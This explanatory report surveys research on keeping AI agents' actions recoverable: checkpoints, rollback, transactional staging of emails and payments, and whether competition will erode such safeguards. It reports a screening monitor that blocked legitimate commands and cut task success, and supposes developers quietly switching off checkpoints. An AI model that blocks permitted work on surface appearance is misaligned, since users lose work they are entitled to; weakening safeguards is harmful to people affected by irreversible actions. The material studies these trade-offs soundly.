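# Competitive pressure on AI developers to relax recoverability requirements for agents

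## What is a recoverability requirement, and why might competition erode it?

A recoverability requirement is a rule that an AI agent must end every executed segment of its work in a recoverable state. Here, an agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. It usually executes part of its plan, stops, checks the result and plans again. An executed segment is the work it does between two stops. A state is recoverable if some known course of action, called the fallback, still leads from it to an acceptable condition. Following the rule has drawbacks, and whether competition between AI developers would erode it depends on how large those drawbacks are and whether buyers value recoverability.

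Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. In one segment, the agent copies the records into the new database and compares the two while the shop's website keeps using the old one. If the comparison reveals damage, such as phone numbers cut to eight digits, the agent deletes the copy and starts again without customers noticing. In the next segment, the agent points the website at the new database and deletes the old one to save storage, having made no backup and skipped the comparison. If someone discovers damage an hour later, the original records are gone. That segment broke the rule even if the copy was perfect, because the agent deleted the old database without a fallback in case the copy was damaged.

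A fallback can also stop being safe to use. If the website has begun to write new orders into the new database, deleting the copy deletes those orders too. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a simple version of this case in SQLite, a small database program. One of the agent's tools created a table, another user added a row, and dropping the table erased the row, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In a second test, the tool made an update permanent before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. The update could be reversed only because the test software had recorded the old values beforehand. Each test used two small invented cases, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

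### The source of the idea in control theory

Engineers have long faced the same difficulty in receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes a controller that measures the state of a machine, computes the best sequence of inputs for the next N steps, applies only the first input, then repeats the process. The difficulty is that a five-second plan can respect every limit and still end with a car at full speed two metres from a wall, so that at some later computation no allowed plan exists.

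The remedy is to require that the last planned state lie in a terminal safe set. A set of states S qualifies if there is a backup controller that, from every state in S, applies an allowed input and keeps the system in S. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simple controller that holds a car near the centre of its lane at low speed.

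A feasible plan then always remains, because the plan can be extended after each step. Suppose the controller has an N-step plan that ends in S and executes the first step. The other N−1 steps are still allowed and still end in S, where the backup controller can add one more allowed step that stays in S. This gives a new N-step plan that ends in S, and the same reasoning applies at every later moment.

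The same argument works if the agent executes several steps before it replans. After k steps, N−k steps of the plan remain, and k steps of the backup controller fill the gap. The appended plan doesn't have to be good. In the algorithm of Koller and colleagues, the controller looks for a better plan each time and uses the old one, with the backup attached, only when it finds none. The argument assumes that the controller predicts the machine's behaviour correctly. Koller and colleagues let the controller learn part of that behaviour from data, so they prove safety only with high probability.

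The planner does not have to be trustworthy. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) puts a filter between a learned controller and the machine. Before each input takes effect, the filter looks for a path from the resulting state to a safe set. If it finds one, it lets the input through. Otherwise, it adjusts the input or falls back on the path it computed at the previous step. This version most closely fits an agent built on a language model, because nobody has to understand how the model arrived at its proposal.

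*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of recoverable states, which contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the terminal set within a fixed time T without leaving the permitted region. This set is larger than the terminal set. For example, it can include a car that is not yet driving slowly in its lane, as long as the backup policy can bring it to that state under those conditions.

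The same literature explains why the rule reduces performance even when everything works. Kim and colleagues note that such a filter checks the backup manoeuvre, not the original plan, so it may intervene even when the original plan would have stayed safe. Performance also depends heavily on how large a safe set the designer can find. Fink notes that a smaller terminal set shrinks the range of starting states from which the controller has any feasible plan. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) reports that such sets are extremely hard to compute for machines with nonlinear behaviour. Designers can instead use states in which the machine is at rest, which are easy to find, but this may drastically shrink the controller's working range.

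Choosing how far ahead to plan also involves a compromise. When Koller and colleagues had a controller explore how a simulated pendulum behaves, planning one step ahead kept the controller within a step of the safe set, and it learned slowly. Planning four steps ahead worked best. With five, the predictions were so uncertain that the controller became too cautious.

Most of the mathematics doesn't apply to agents that work on software and with people, because nobody has equations for how a database, a payment network and several thousand customers will respond. Developers can still follow the rule that each segment should end where a fallback exists, but they have no proof that the fallback would work, so somebody has to test it on the particular system.

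### Exact restoration and acceptable fallback

The requirement comes in two strengths. Under exact restoration, the agent must be able to bring back the earlier state. According to Waghmare and Sufi, this requires a full record of that state, authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The usual method is to save a copy of the state at one moment, called a checkpoint, and return to it later, which is called a rollback.

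The weaker requirement is that the agent can reach an acceptable fallback state, which may be a new one. To get there, the agent can also use compensating actions, which offset earlier actions it cannot erase, as a refund offsets a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's actions and, when a task fails and cannot be repaired, compensates for them in reverse order, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. Using the log also avoids relying on the language model to work out how to recover, when it might invent a step that never happened.

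A file edit meets both the weaker and stronger forms of the requirement if the agent saved the old version. But in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased whatever a second writer had added since. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the second writer's work if it was in a different paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

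For payments, requiring exact restoration differs from requiring only an acceptable fallback. Exact restoration forbids a segment from ending with money in someone else's account, because the recipient has already received it. An acceptable fallback may exist, depending on who controls the return of the money. A shop can refund a customer it has charged, but if it pays the wrong supplier, it has to ask the supplier to return the money. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) accordingly treats a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee as compensable and a settled financial transaction as irreversible, meaning that no compensation exists or that it costs too much.

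Email is a harder case, and the classifications disagree. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. Each view fits some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo sending a customer list to a stranger. Requiring exact restoration would let the agent draft emails but not send them. The weaker requirement would let it send any email whose effects a correction could adequately repair, but someone has to decide what counts as adequate. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore relax the requirement without abolishing it, by gradually counting more outcomes as acceptable.

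The agent can postpone the problem by preparing an outside effect and holding it back until a check has taken place. An email would wait in an outbox, for example, and a payment in a queue. Staging effects this way keeps the segment recoverable, and it is in the spirit of Zhai and colleagues' advice to arrange work so that irreversible steps come late. But the email must eventually go out for the task to succeed. A literal requirement of exact restoration would never let the agent send it, so a human would have to.

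Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 agent tools gives a rough idea of how much work each strength of requirement would rule out. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 31 exactly restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible. The labels are AI-assisted drafts that describe each tool's broadest effect before anyone adds a backup. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI help, his ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases, and where they differed, his were mostly stricter. Even so, a developer that required exact restoration and used such tools without adding backups would leave its agents able to do little except read. Only the weaker requirement, supplemented by backups and staging, has much prospect of commercial use.

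### The alignment tax

In AI safety, an alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. In the migration example, the tax includes delay while the agent compares the two databases or an email waits for its check, storage for the backup, and computing time to plan a fallback. Some tasks also fail or are refused because the agent cannot find a fallback for a step that would have gone well. Engineers must also work out beforehand how to undo the effects of every tool.

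The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two forms. Before the agent changes anything, the gate searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is too low. One irreversible step brings the score to zero. The search relies on a list of which action undoes which, and someone has to write it by hand for each new field of work.

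The tax can also be negative, if the safety measure improves performance. On simulated airline bookings, the gate raised the average task score of four of the six models that Kang and colleagues tested, and lowered it for the two that scored highest without it. This pattern is a reason to doubt that the tax will vanish by itself, since buyers tend to want the strongest models. However, only six models were tested, and the score measures finished tasks, not harm avoided.

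### Two rival predictions

Suppose two developers sell equally capable agents, but only one follows the recoverability requirement. A buyer tries both on a small migration. The unrestricted agent finishes sooner, costs less, and never stops to ask permission. If the accident the rule guards against happens once in several thousand runs, it almost certainly won't happen in the trial. The buyer chooses the unrestricted agent based on what they can measure. The other developer then loses customers or loosens its rule, perhaps without announcing it. It can lengthen the segments so that checks come less often, or ship the product with checkpoints switched off. On this prediction, competition erodes the requirement because rivals without it win.

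Research on agents shows a neglect of recovery that would be consistent with competitive pressure. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving that information than into governing or recovering it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". But this is weak evidence about markets, because researchers choose their topics for many reasons and a company can get a good deal of rollback from ordinary backup software.

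The opposing prediction is that buyers will prefer agents whose errors they can undo. A retailer that loses its customer records bears much of the loss itself, and it knows this before buying an agent. It may pay more for a recoverable agent, or trust it with work it would not give to one whose errors are permanent. Recoverability also helps when the agent has made no mistake but the user has changed their mind. Zhai and colleagues interrupted agents in the middle of tasks with altered instructions. A method that returned only to the earliest action in conflict with the new instructions did as well as starting over, while discarding 14.6 times fewer steps of finished work. The tools were simulated, and every interruption was designed to contradict an action that needed compensating, so the figure doesn't show how much work the method would save in ordinary use. Still, a buyer could notice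 the advantage within the first week.

The predictions differ on what buyers can see and who bears the harm from an accident, and the answers may vary by type of action. The retailer bears the loss if the agent deletes the retailer's own records, but if the agent sends those records to a stranger, much of the harm falls on customers who had no say in choosing the agent. Competition might therefore preserve the rollback of files and databases, which buyers want for themselves, but erode the pause before an email or a payment, which delays the buyer and mostly protects other people. How large a burden buyers will accept before they leave also depends on prices and on how often accidents happen.

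## What does recoverability cost when the agent works inside a sandbox?

A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, in which an agent can run commands without affecting the host computer. Recoverability should be easiest to provide here, because the developer controls everything the agent can change and can save a copy of it beforehand. Even exact restoration becomes an ordinary engineering problem. The developer then has to weigh only the time and memory needed to save states and any increase or decrease in how often the agent finishes its task.

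### Why files and processes must go back together

A coding agent's sandbox contains files on disk and running processes whose memory refers to those files. Suppose an agent loads a table of customer records into an open Python session, deletes a column there and saves the file. If the developer restores only the file, the session still holds the table without the column, and the next save writes the damaged version over the restored one. If the developer restores only the session, its memory no longer matches the file. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves and restores the two together.

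Many agent systems can restore files but not what the running process held in memory. Dong and colleagues point out that two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, have this limitation because they reset their files with the version-control program Git. To recover what was in memory, the system has to start again and repeat every earlier action, which takes longer the more actions the agent has taken.

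### How DeltaBox makes a checkpoint

Very little changes between one step of a coding agent and the next. Dong and colleagues measured an average change of 12.2% in process memory and about 0.005% in the file system. Older tools mostly copy far more than that, so DeltaBox saves only the differences.

For files, DeltaBox builds on overlayfs, a Linux file system made of stacked layers. The agent sees one set of folders, but everything it writes goes into the top layer. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes that layer and adds an empty writable one above it. If the agent then edits an old file, the change goes into the new layer and the old version stays intact underneath. To roll back, DeltaBox restores the stack of layers it recorded at the checkpoint and adds a new writable layer on top. This switch takes the same time however old the checkpoint is.

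Standard overlayfs fixes its stack of layers when it is mounted, so changing the stack while an agent is working would mean restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the tests. Dong and colleagues wrote a version that changes the stack in place and redirects any files the agent already has open.

DeltaBox checkpoints processes with fork, an operation that duplicates a running process almost instantly. The two copies share memory, and the operating system copies a part of it only when one of them writes to that part. At each checkpoint, the agent's process forks and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process and forks the frozen one, and the new copy continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. DeltaBox also writes the changed memory to disk in the background, so if it later discards the frozen process to free memory,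 it can still restore the checkpoint in 9.29 milliseconds.

DeltaBox saves the files and the process while the agent waits for the language model to choose the next action. The previous action has finished by then, so the files and the process can't get out of sync. A separate program holds the connection to the model, so the reply can keep arriving during the checkpoint.

### What a checkpoint costs in time

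A DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds without delaying the agent, and a rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Dong and colleagues ran the same coding workload on five alternatives that also restore files and processes.

| Method | How it recovers the running process | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy and replay | repeats all earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
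| Firecracker snapshots | saves changed memory of the virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | saves the process to disk | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | saves changed memory of the virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | saves changed memory of the virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | forks a frozen copy of the process | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Tools that save only files are not always faster. Dong and colleagues give ranges of 100 milliseconds to 1 second for saving a second working copy in Git and 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds for saving a Docker container. Disk snapshots with Btrfs or LVM are the fastest of the older methods, at 10 to 100 milliseconds, but they also do not save the running process.

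Saving and restoring states took up 39–51% of total run time on E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% on DeltaBox. The workload was unusually demanding. The agent was repairing software by tree search, in which it tries several continuations from one point, scores them and goes back to the most promising. A run of 30 rounds involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks. An ordinary agent works forward in a single line and may never roll back.

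Such an agent would still spend time on checkpoints, which caused 71% of the overhead on E2B and 55% on CubeSandbox. By a rough estimate from the published figures, a linear run that saved its state at every step and never went back would take about 50% longer on either system. Saving only at every tenth step would reduce the delay to about 5%. Under a recoverability requirement, an agent needs a fallback at the end of each executed segment, so the delay depends heavily on how long developers let the segments be.

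The relative delay from snapshots also depends on the model's speed. The reported times imply that the model's reply and the resulting action together took only about two seconds per round. If the model needed twenty seconds, a one-second snapshot at every step would add around 5%. Customers would therefore notice checkpoints made with existing tools if the agent were fast, but might hardly notice them if it were slow.

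Developers also have a reason to build fast rollback that has nothing to do with safety. In reinforcement learning, they train an agent by starting many copies of it from the same state and rewarding the successful ones, and the processors may stand idle while the sandboxes start. Dong and colleagues estimate that DeltaBox would keep the processors busy 95–97% of the time, against 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox. The estimate applies to training that waits for every sandbox to be ready, and some production systems avoid this wait. But a developer that already has fast rollback for training can offer it to customers at little extra cost.

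### Memory, storage and engineering work

Each frozen process takes up memory. When Dong and colleagues set no limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints and kept growing. DeltaBox can cap the number of frozen processes and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach. It can also skip the process copy after commands that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in one run. If the agent returns to such a point, DeltaBox restores the last full checkpoint and reruns the read-only commands. A linear agent could discard old checkpoints more freely, provided nobody will need to go back that far.

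DeltaBox uses a modest amount of disk space because it copies only the blocks that an edit changes. For edits to files of 128 to 256 kilobytes, it wrote an average of 174 kilobytes to disk, compared with 320.5 kilobytes when the file system copied whole files.

Most of the engineering work comes at the start. DeltaBox adds about 1,800 lines of code to overlayfs and another 3,800 to manage processes, and connecting it to an existing agent took another 500 to 2,200 lines. Dong and colleagues have released the code, so a rival would not have to repeat most of this work. DeltaBox cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a change to a remote database.

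### Whether agents do better when they can go back

Checkpoints that use few resources keep the overhead of recoverability low. Recoverability gives a net benefit only if checkpoints also help the agent finish its work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentRewind* by letting agents decide when to return to an earlier state.

Each time the model responds, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, which is the record of messages, commands and results that the model reads before it acts. The checkpoint does not include running processes. An agent that considers itself stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints and choose one. It also writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context and adds the note, so the agent resumes with a warning. AgentRewind rebuilds the earlier steps from a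 log without running the commands again.

For the main test, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 checks in a fixed order, which the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program runs the checks and describes the first one that failed. The agent can keep trying until it passes every check or fails the same one five times in a row.

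Agents that could rewind solved more tasks than agents that could only carry on. GPT-5.4 was tested in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With rewinding, its success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9% in the other two. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini improved from 33.7% to 51.2%. The advantage was slight on tasks that took few steps and much larger on longer ones.

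One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and then catalogue a folder that included six deliberately damaged files, which it had to leave unchanged. Under every approach, the agent at some point ran the catalogue program with a setting that overwrote the damaged files. The agent that could only continue from its current state tried to recreate them, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs. It hadn't completed the task after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and passed.

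Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from identical copies, with and without the ability to rewind. The agent recovered in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without. This is a cleaner comparison than the success rates because both versions started with the same mistakes. Even with rewinding, most of the failed runs did not recover.

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Success fell to 43.9% when AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, well below the 62.2% of the agent that never went back. In that case, the context matches an earlier point while the files contain later changes. DeltaBox is designed to prevent this kind of mismatch. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, presumably because the agent had no record of what had failed and tried it again. Restoring the files but not the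 context gave 65.9%, slightly better than never going back.

### Why screening each action did worse

A developer could try to prevent bad actions instead of undoing them. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with a small monitoring model that checked every command before it ran and blocked those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the success rate dropped from 62.2% to 34.1%. With GPT-5.4 mini, it hardly changed (36.2% against 33.7%).

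They did not isolate the cause, but it may have been the monitor's instructions, which were to block commands that exposed passwords or destroyed a repository's records. Yet one task requires the agent to extract leaked passwords from a repository and then rewrite its history to remove every trace of them. This kind of work looks dangerous when each command is judged separately. The software also blocked a command whenever it couldn't read the monitor's reply. With a checkpoint, nobody has to decide in advance whether a command is safe, as long as the command's effects stay in the sandbox.

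The test used a single small monitor, and a better one might block less legitimate work. MettleBench also measures finished tasks rather than avoided harm, so the result shows that screening can reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes, but it doesn't show that screening is worthless.

### Is the tax negative?

Several features of the AgentRewind experiment make the gain from recoverability look larger than a customer should expect. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a developer would want recoverability even if nobody required it.

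Zhuang and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the method. They required tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and many of the tasks involve operations that destroy information. Rollback helps most on tasks like these, though every task can be solved without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the method raised the score from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more tasks out of 89.

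The gain from AgentRewind also depends on what it is compared with. With GPT-5.4, an agent that restarted after each failure, with notes on its earlier attempts, solved 78.0% of MettleBench tasks. A developer that already offers such restarts would gain 9.8 percentage points from AgentRewind, not 25.6. With the smaller model, the gain over restarting was not statistically significant.

The agents also received accurate feedback after each failed submission. A program checked the work against the requirements and reported what was wrong, and the agent could then decide to go back. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can provide similar feedback, but someone who asks for a market report usually can't. An agent that hasn't detected its failure has no reason to use its checkpoints.

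Retrying also costs money, because developers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text. The experiment set no limit on steps, time or tokens. Agents with AgentRewind kept improving after the others had levelled off, so they presumably kept using tokens. The log records the tokens used in each call, but Zhuang and colleagues publish no totals for tokens or storage. Without those totals, readers cannot tell whether an agent with AgentRewind would outperform an ordinary agent on the same budget.

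*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to an answer, because it caps the number of steps and counts the extra ones. In its system, a reviewer (the same language model in a different role) inspects the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent asks. If the reviewer decides that the current approach has failed, the system returns to the latest checkpoint from which the obstacle can be avoided. It keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt but removes claims about the present. For example, an agent that found a key in a drawer and was then rolled back should remember where the key is, but not believe that it is still holding the key.

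The full system had a higher average success rate than a plain agent across three sets of tasks (household chores, simple science experiments and research questions) with each of three models. The rate rose from 39.2% to 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9% to 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 71.9% to 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the science tasks, Yu and colleagues also ran a version that kept the reviewer and the lessons but never restored a state. Comparing it with the full system shows the overhead of rollback alone. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

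| Model | Solved without rollback | Solved with rollback | Steps per task without | Steps per task with | Extra steps per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.0% | 36.7% | 43.1 | 51.5 | about 310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 36.5 | 42.4 | about 95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 79.7% | 31.7 | 39.2 | about 185 |

Rollback also added between one and two calls per task to the reviewer and its helpers. With rollback, the agent solves more tasks but uses 16–24% more steps. A customer who loses an afternoon whenever the agent fails will gladly accept a few hundred extra steps, but one who runs thousands of cheap tasks and can ignore the failures may not.

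Both experiments also leave out the part of the requirement likely to be most burdensome, a ban on acting when no fallback exists. They measured how much the agent benefits from having the option to return to a checkpoint, in environments where almost everything could be restored. The omission makes little difference inside a sandbox, where a fallback nearly always exists.

### How many failures a checkpoint can repair

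Restoring a saved state helps little if the mistake is in the plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, to the original error. They judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the agents would have repeated the error because it was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.

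A language model made these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks to check them. Still, 35 out of 95 (37%) is close to the 30% of failed runs that AgentRewind rescued, although the tasks and methods differ. Wang and colleagues also found that in 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Getting agents to act on evidence they already have might therefore rescue more runs than improving checkpoints would.

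The timing of errors also affects how much storage is needed. In the larger of the two collections studied, the median error arose 18% of the way through the run. A developer that keeps only the latest checkpoint would technically meet a recoverability requirement, but by the time anyone noticed the mistake, the checkpoint would already contain it. Keeping early checkpoints takes more memory or disk space.

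### When going back does harm

An agent can also abandon work that would have succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent that returned to the start after every failed submission solved 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for the agent that carried on. A small repair would presumably have been enough after some of those failed submissions. Selective rollback did much less damage. When Zhuang and colleagues paired 246 runs on MettleBench with GPT-5.4, only the agent with AgentRewind succeeded in 69 pairs, and only the agent without it succeeded in six. Those six may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same agent often end differently.

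The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the harm from rollback depends on how well the system chooses when and where to go back. With Qwen3.8-27B, the version without rollback solved 75.6% of the science tasks. Always returning to the start lowered this to 71.6%, and choosing the checkpoint in a single pass lowered it to 72.0%. A version that reviewed the run only on an adjustable schedule, ignoring the agent's requests, rolled back more often than the full system and solved 70.1%. The differences are small, at 10 to 15 tasks out of 271, but all three versions solved fewer tasks than the one without rollback.

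GA-Rollback, an earlier method that goes back whenever it detects an unreliable step, produced a more dramatic result, but that result deserves less weight. With DeepSeek-V3, the method averaged 47.7%, against 62.9% for the plain agent. It lost 23 percentage points on the household tasks, but rolled back only 0.22 times per task. Even if every rollback had ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded, rollbacks could not explain the whole loss. The method's extra checks, or the way Yu and colleagues implemented it, must have contributed.

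None of these experiments measured the harm directly by rolling back some of the runs that were on course to succeed. Even if the harm turns out to be large, it would be an argument against rolling back too readily, not against the recoverability requirement, which obliges the agent only to have a fallback at the end of each segment. A developer that saves every checkpoint but lets the agent go back only after a failed test, or when the customer asks, would avoid most of the harm but still have the overhead of the checkpoints.

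## What does it cost when the agent acts on other people's systems?

Restoring a sandbox doesn't recall an email or a payment, because the recipient's mail server and the bank keep their own records, which the developer has no authority to change.

Rollback can cause a second mistake. Suppose an agent emails a customer a confirmation and then crashes. If the developer restores a checkpoint from before the email, the agent has no record of sending it and sends it again. Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments must stay traceable to the internal records that authorised them. A developer therefore needs a log that survives the rollback, as well as other ways to keep outside actions recoverable.

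### Staging, compensating and holding back

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the other bookings are useless and the email is false.

The agent can stage the email, so the software around it sends the message only after all the bookings succeed and deletes it if one fails. This leaves nothing to undo, but it works only for actions that can wait and whose results the agent doesn't need yet.

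Staging the hotel reservation would risk losing the room to someone else. The agent therefore reserves the room at once and, as a compensating action, cancels it if the flight booking fails. The hotel sees both the reservation and the cancellation, and it may keep a fee.

If several agents share the same systems, an agent may have to wait to send an email even after its own work has passed its checks, because another agent may still be changing the booking that the email describes. The software can hold the email, or any other irreversible action, until all earlier work on that booking has finished.

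All of these methods require software that can track which actions belong together. Database engineers call such a group a transaction, and either all of its changes take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this idea to agents. The effects of a transaction become visible only after the required checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever it can. It may not be able to do this for every action because, as Sun and colleagues note, agents often use outside tools that don't support transactions. Their own system analyses data in a workspace, where it can discard failed attempts, so the 10.6% improvement they report over other agents is little evidence of how well the approach would work for emails and payments.

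Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system that uses transactions to repair cloud services. It saves a checkpoint for each repair and records its actions. Whether the repair is kept depends on a score for the severity of the fault. If the repair is rejected, a separate undo agent reverses the actions. This can restore an old configuration, but it can't recover the orders that customers couldn't place while a website was down.

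### How Atomix decides when an email may leave

Atomix is a program of about 2,000 lines that sits between agents and their tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies which records a call touches, what type of effect it has and, where possible, how to undo it. Atomix immediately carries out reversible actions, such as reservations. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, and notifies the agent that they are queued.

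When the agent finishes a group of actions, the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, and no more actions can join it. Without the seal, Atomix couldn't check whether it had received everything the email depends on.

Atomix then checks whether earlier work is still under way. Each transaction T has a number e(T), which gives its place in the order of work. Each record r has a counter F(r), called its frontier, which reaches the value e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. Atomix commits a sealed transaction only when

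F(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or may change.

Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling an order while transaction 6 is changing the delivery address on the same order and has an email waiting to be sent. The order's counter is at 5, so transaction 6 has to wait. When transaction 5 finishes, the counter moves to 6, and Atomix checks whether the order has changed since transaction 6 read it. Transaction 5 cancelled it, so Atomix deletes the email, undoes the address change and runs transaction 6 again with the new information. An agent working on a different order doesn't have to wait, because that order has its own counter.

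Atomix doesn't check whether the email makes sense. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 transactions with invalid content, and it committed all of them. It stopped all 22 once they added a separate content check.

### How well Atomix stops emails that should not go out

For their main test of irreversible actions, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that included sending an email. In 500 trials, they introduced a problem that should have stopped the email, such as a failed tool, a time-out or a change to the information it relied on. Atomix sent none. With compensation alone, 400 emails went out, since no later action can unsend an email. A system that restored a checkpoint and repeated the steps sent 200, because repeating the steps sent the email again. In another 500 trials where the email was valid, every method sent it.

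Atomix's perfect score follows almost directly from its design, because it doesn't release the email until the rest of the work has succeeded. Two other methods that held back the email also sent none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. These results depend on someone classifying the tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails were sent.

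They also tested how well agents recover from faults, using 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, a rate meant to stress the system rather than resemble ordinary use. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without duplicate actions or other unwanted leftover effects. With six other methods, it completed between 0% and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps resulted in 53%, only one task fewer than Atomix. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is therefore mainly that it controls what leaves the system.

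### How Cordon checks the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether an action should go out at all. In its example, an agent investigating a website failure reads logs that contain a secret access key. It summarises the logs and prepares a message to the company's engineers. Each step is normal on its own, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

Cordon holds the agent's file changes in a temporary copy, called shadow state, and its messages in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the logs. At the end, it checks the whole chain. If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the message; otherwise it discards both. Some messages also need a person's approval. Cordon can't undo a message after sending it. It also can't protect against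 effects it doesn't observe, so it either blocks tools it can't observe or records that they fall outside its protection.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An ordinary agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Rules modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14 cases and detected it afterwards in another five. Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers wrote both Cordon and the workflows, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle risks they hadn't thought of.

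Cordon did not reduce success on harmless tasks selected from two public benchmarks. On one, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On the other, it was 100% with or without Cordon.

### Why the computing cost is small

Atomix's wrapper takes 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 for a version without transactions. Mohammadi and colleagues say a tool call typically takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Even for a 50-millisecond call, the wrapper adds only about 0.015%, slightly more than the 0.01% they give as the upper limit. Over 1,000 calls, it would add less than eight milliseconds. In one test without faults, the agent finished in 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 without it, but the difference is presumably due to chance.

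Cordon does more work because it copies the agent's files and traces how each result was used. This took 22–23% of the running time, or roughly four seconds per task, excluding the wait for approvals. Cordon's runs were still 24.6–27.9% shorter than the ordinary agent's, partly because it stopped risky work early. Customers whose tasks contain nothing to stop shouldn't expect the same reduction.

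Waiting for approvals more than cancelled out Cordon's time savings. When Cordon requested approvals and always received them, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 for the ordinary agent. The published times imply that each approval took about 12 or 13 seconds. A manager who is in a meeting or asleep would take much longer to respond.

### Waiting for other work and for replies

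Agents may also have to wait for each other. In one test by Mohammadi and colleagues, a single lock let only one agent work at a time, and 64 agents working on unrelated orders waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task. Atomix eliminated this wait by giving each order its own counter. When agents needed the same orders and a real language model planned the changes, the wait was still 635 milliseconds per run with Atomix, compared with 1,651 with the single lock. If an agent hangs, every agent waiting behind it is stuck until a time limit expires.

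Staging causes a different problem when the agent needs a reply. Suppose an agent must ask a supplier for a price before it can choose a product. Atomix can return a notice that the question is queued, but the supplier hasn't received it and so can't answer. If the developer has put the question and the purchase in the same transaction, the agent gets stuck, because Atomix won't send the question until the transaction ends and the agent needs the reply to finish it.

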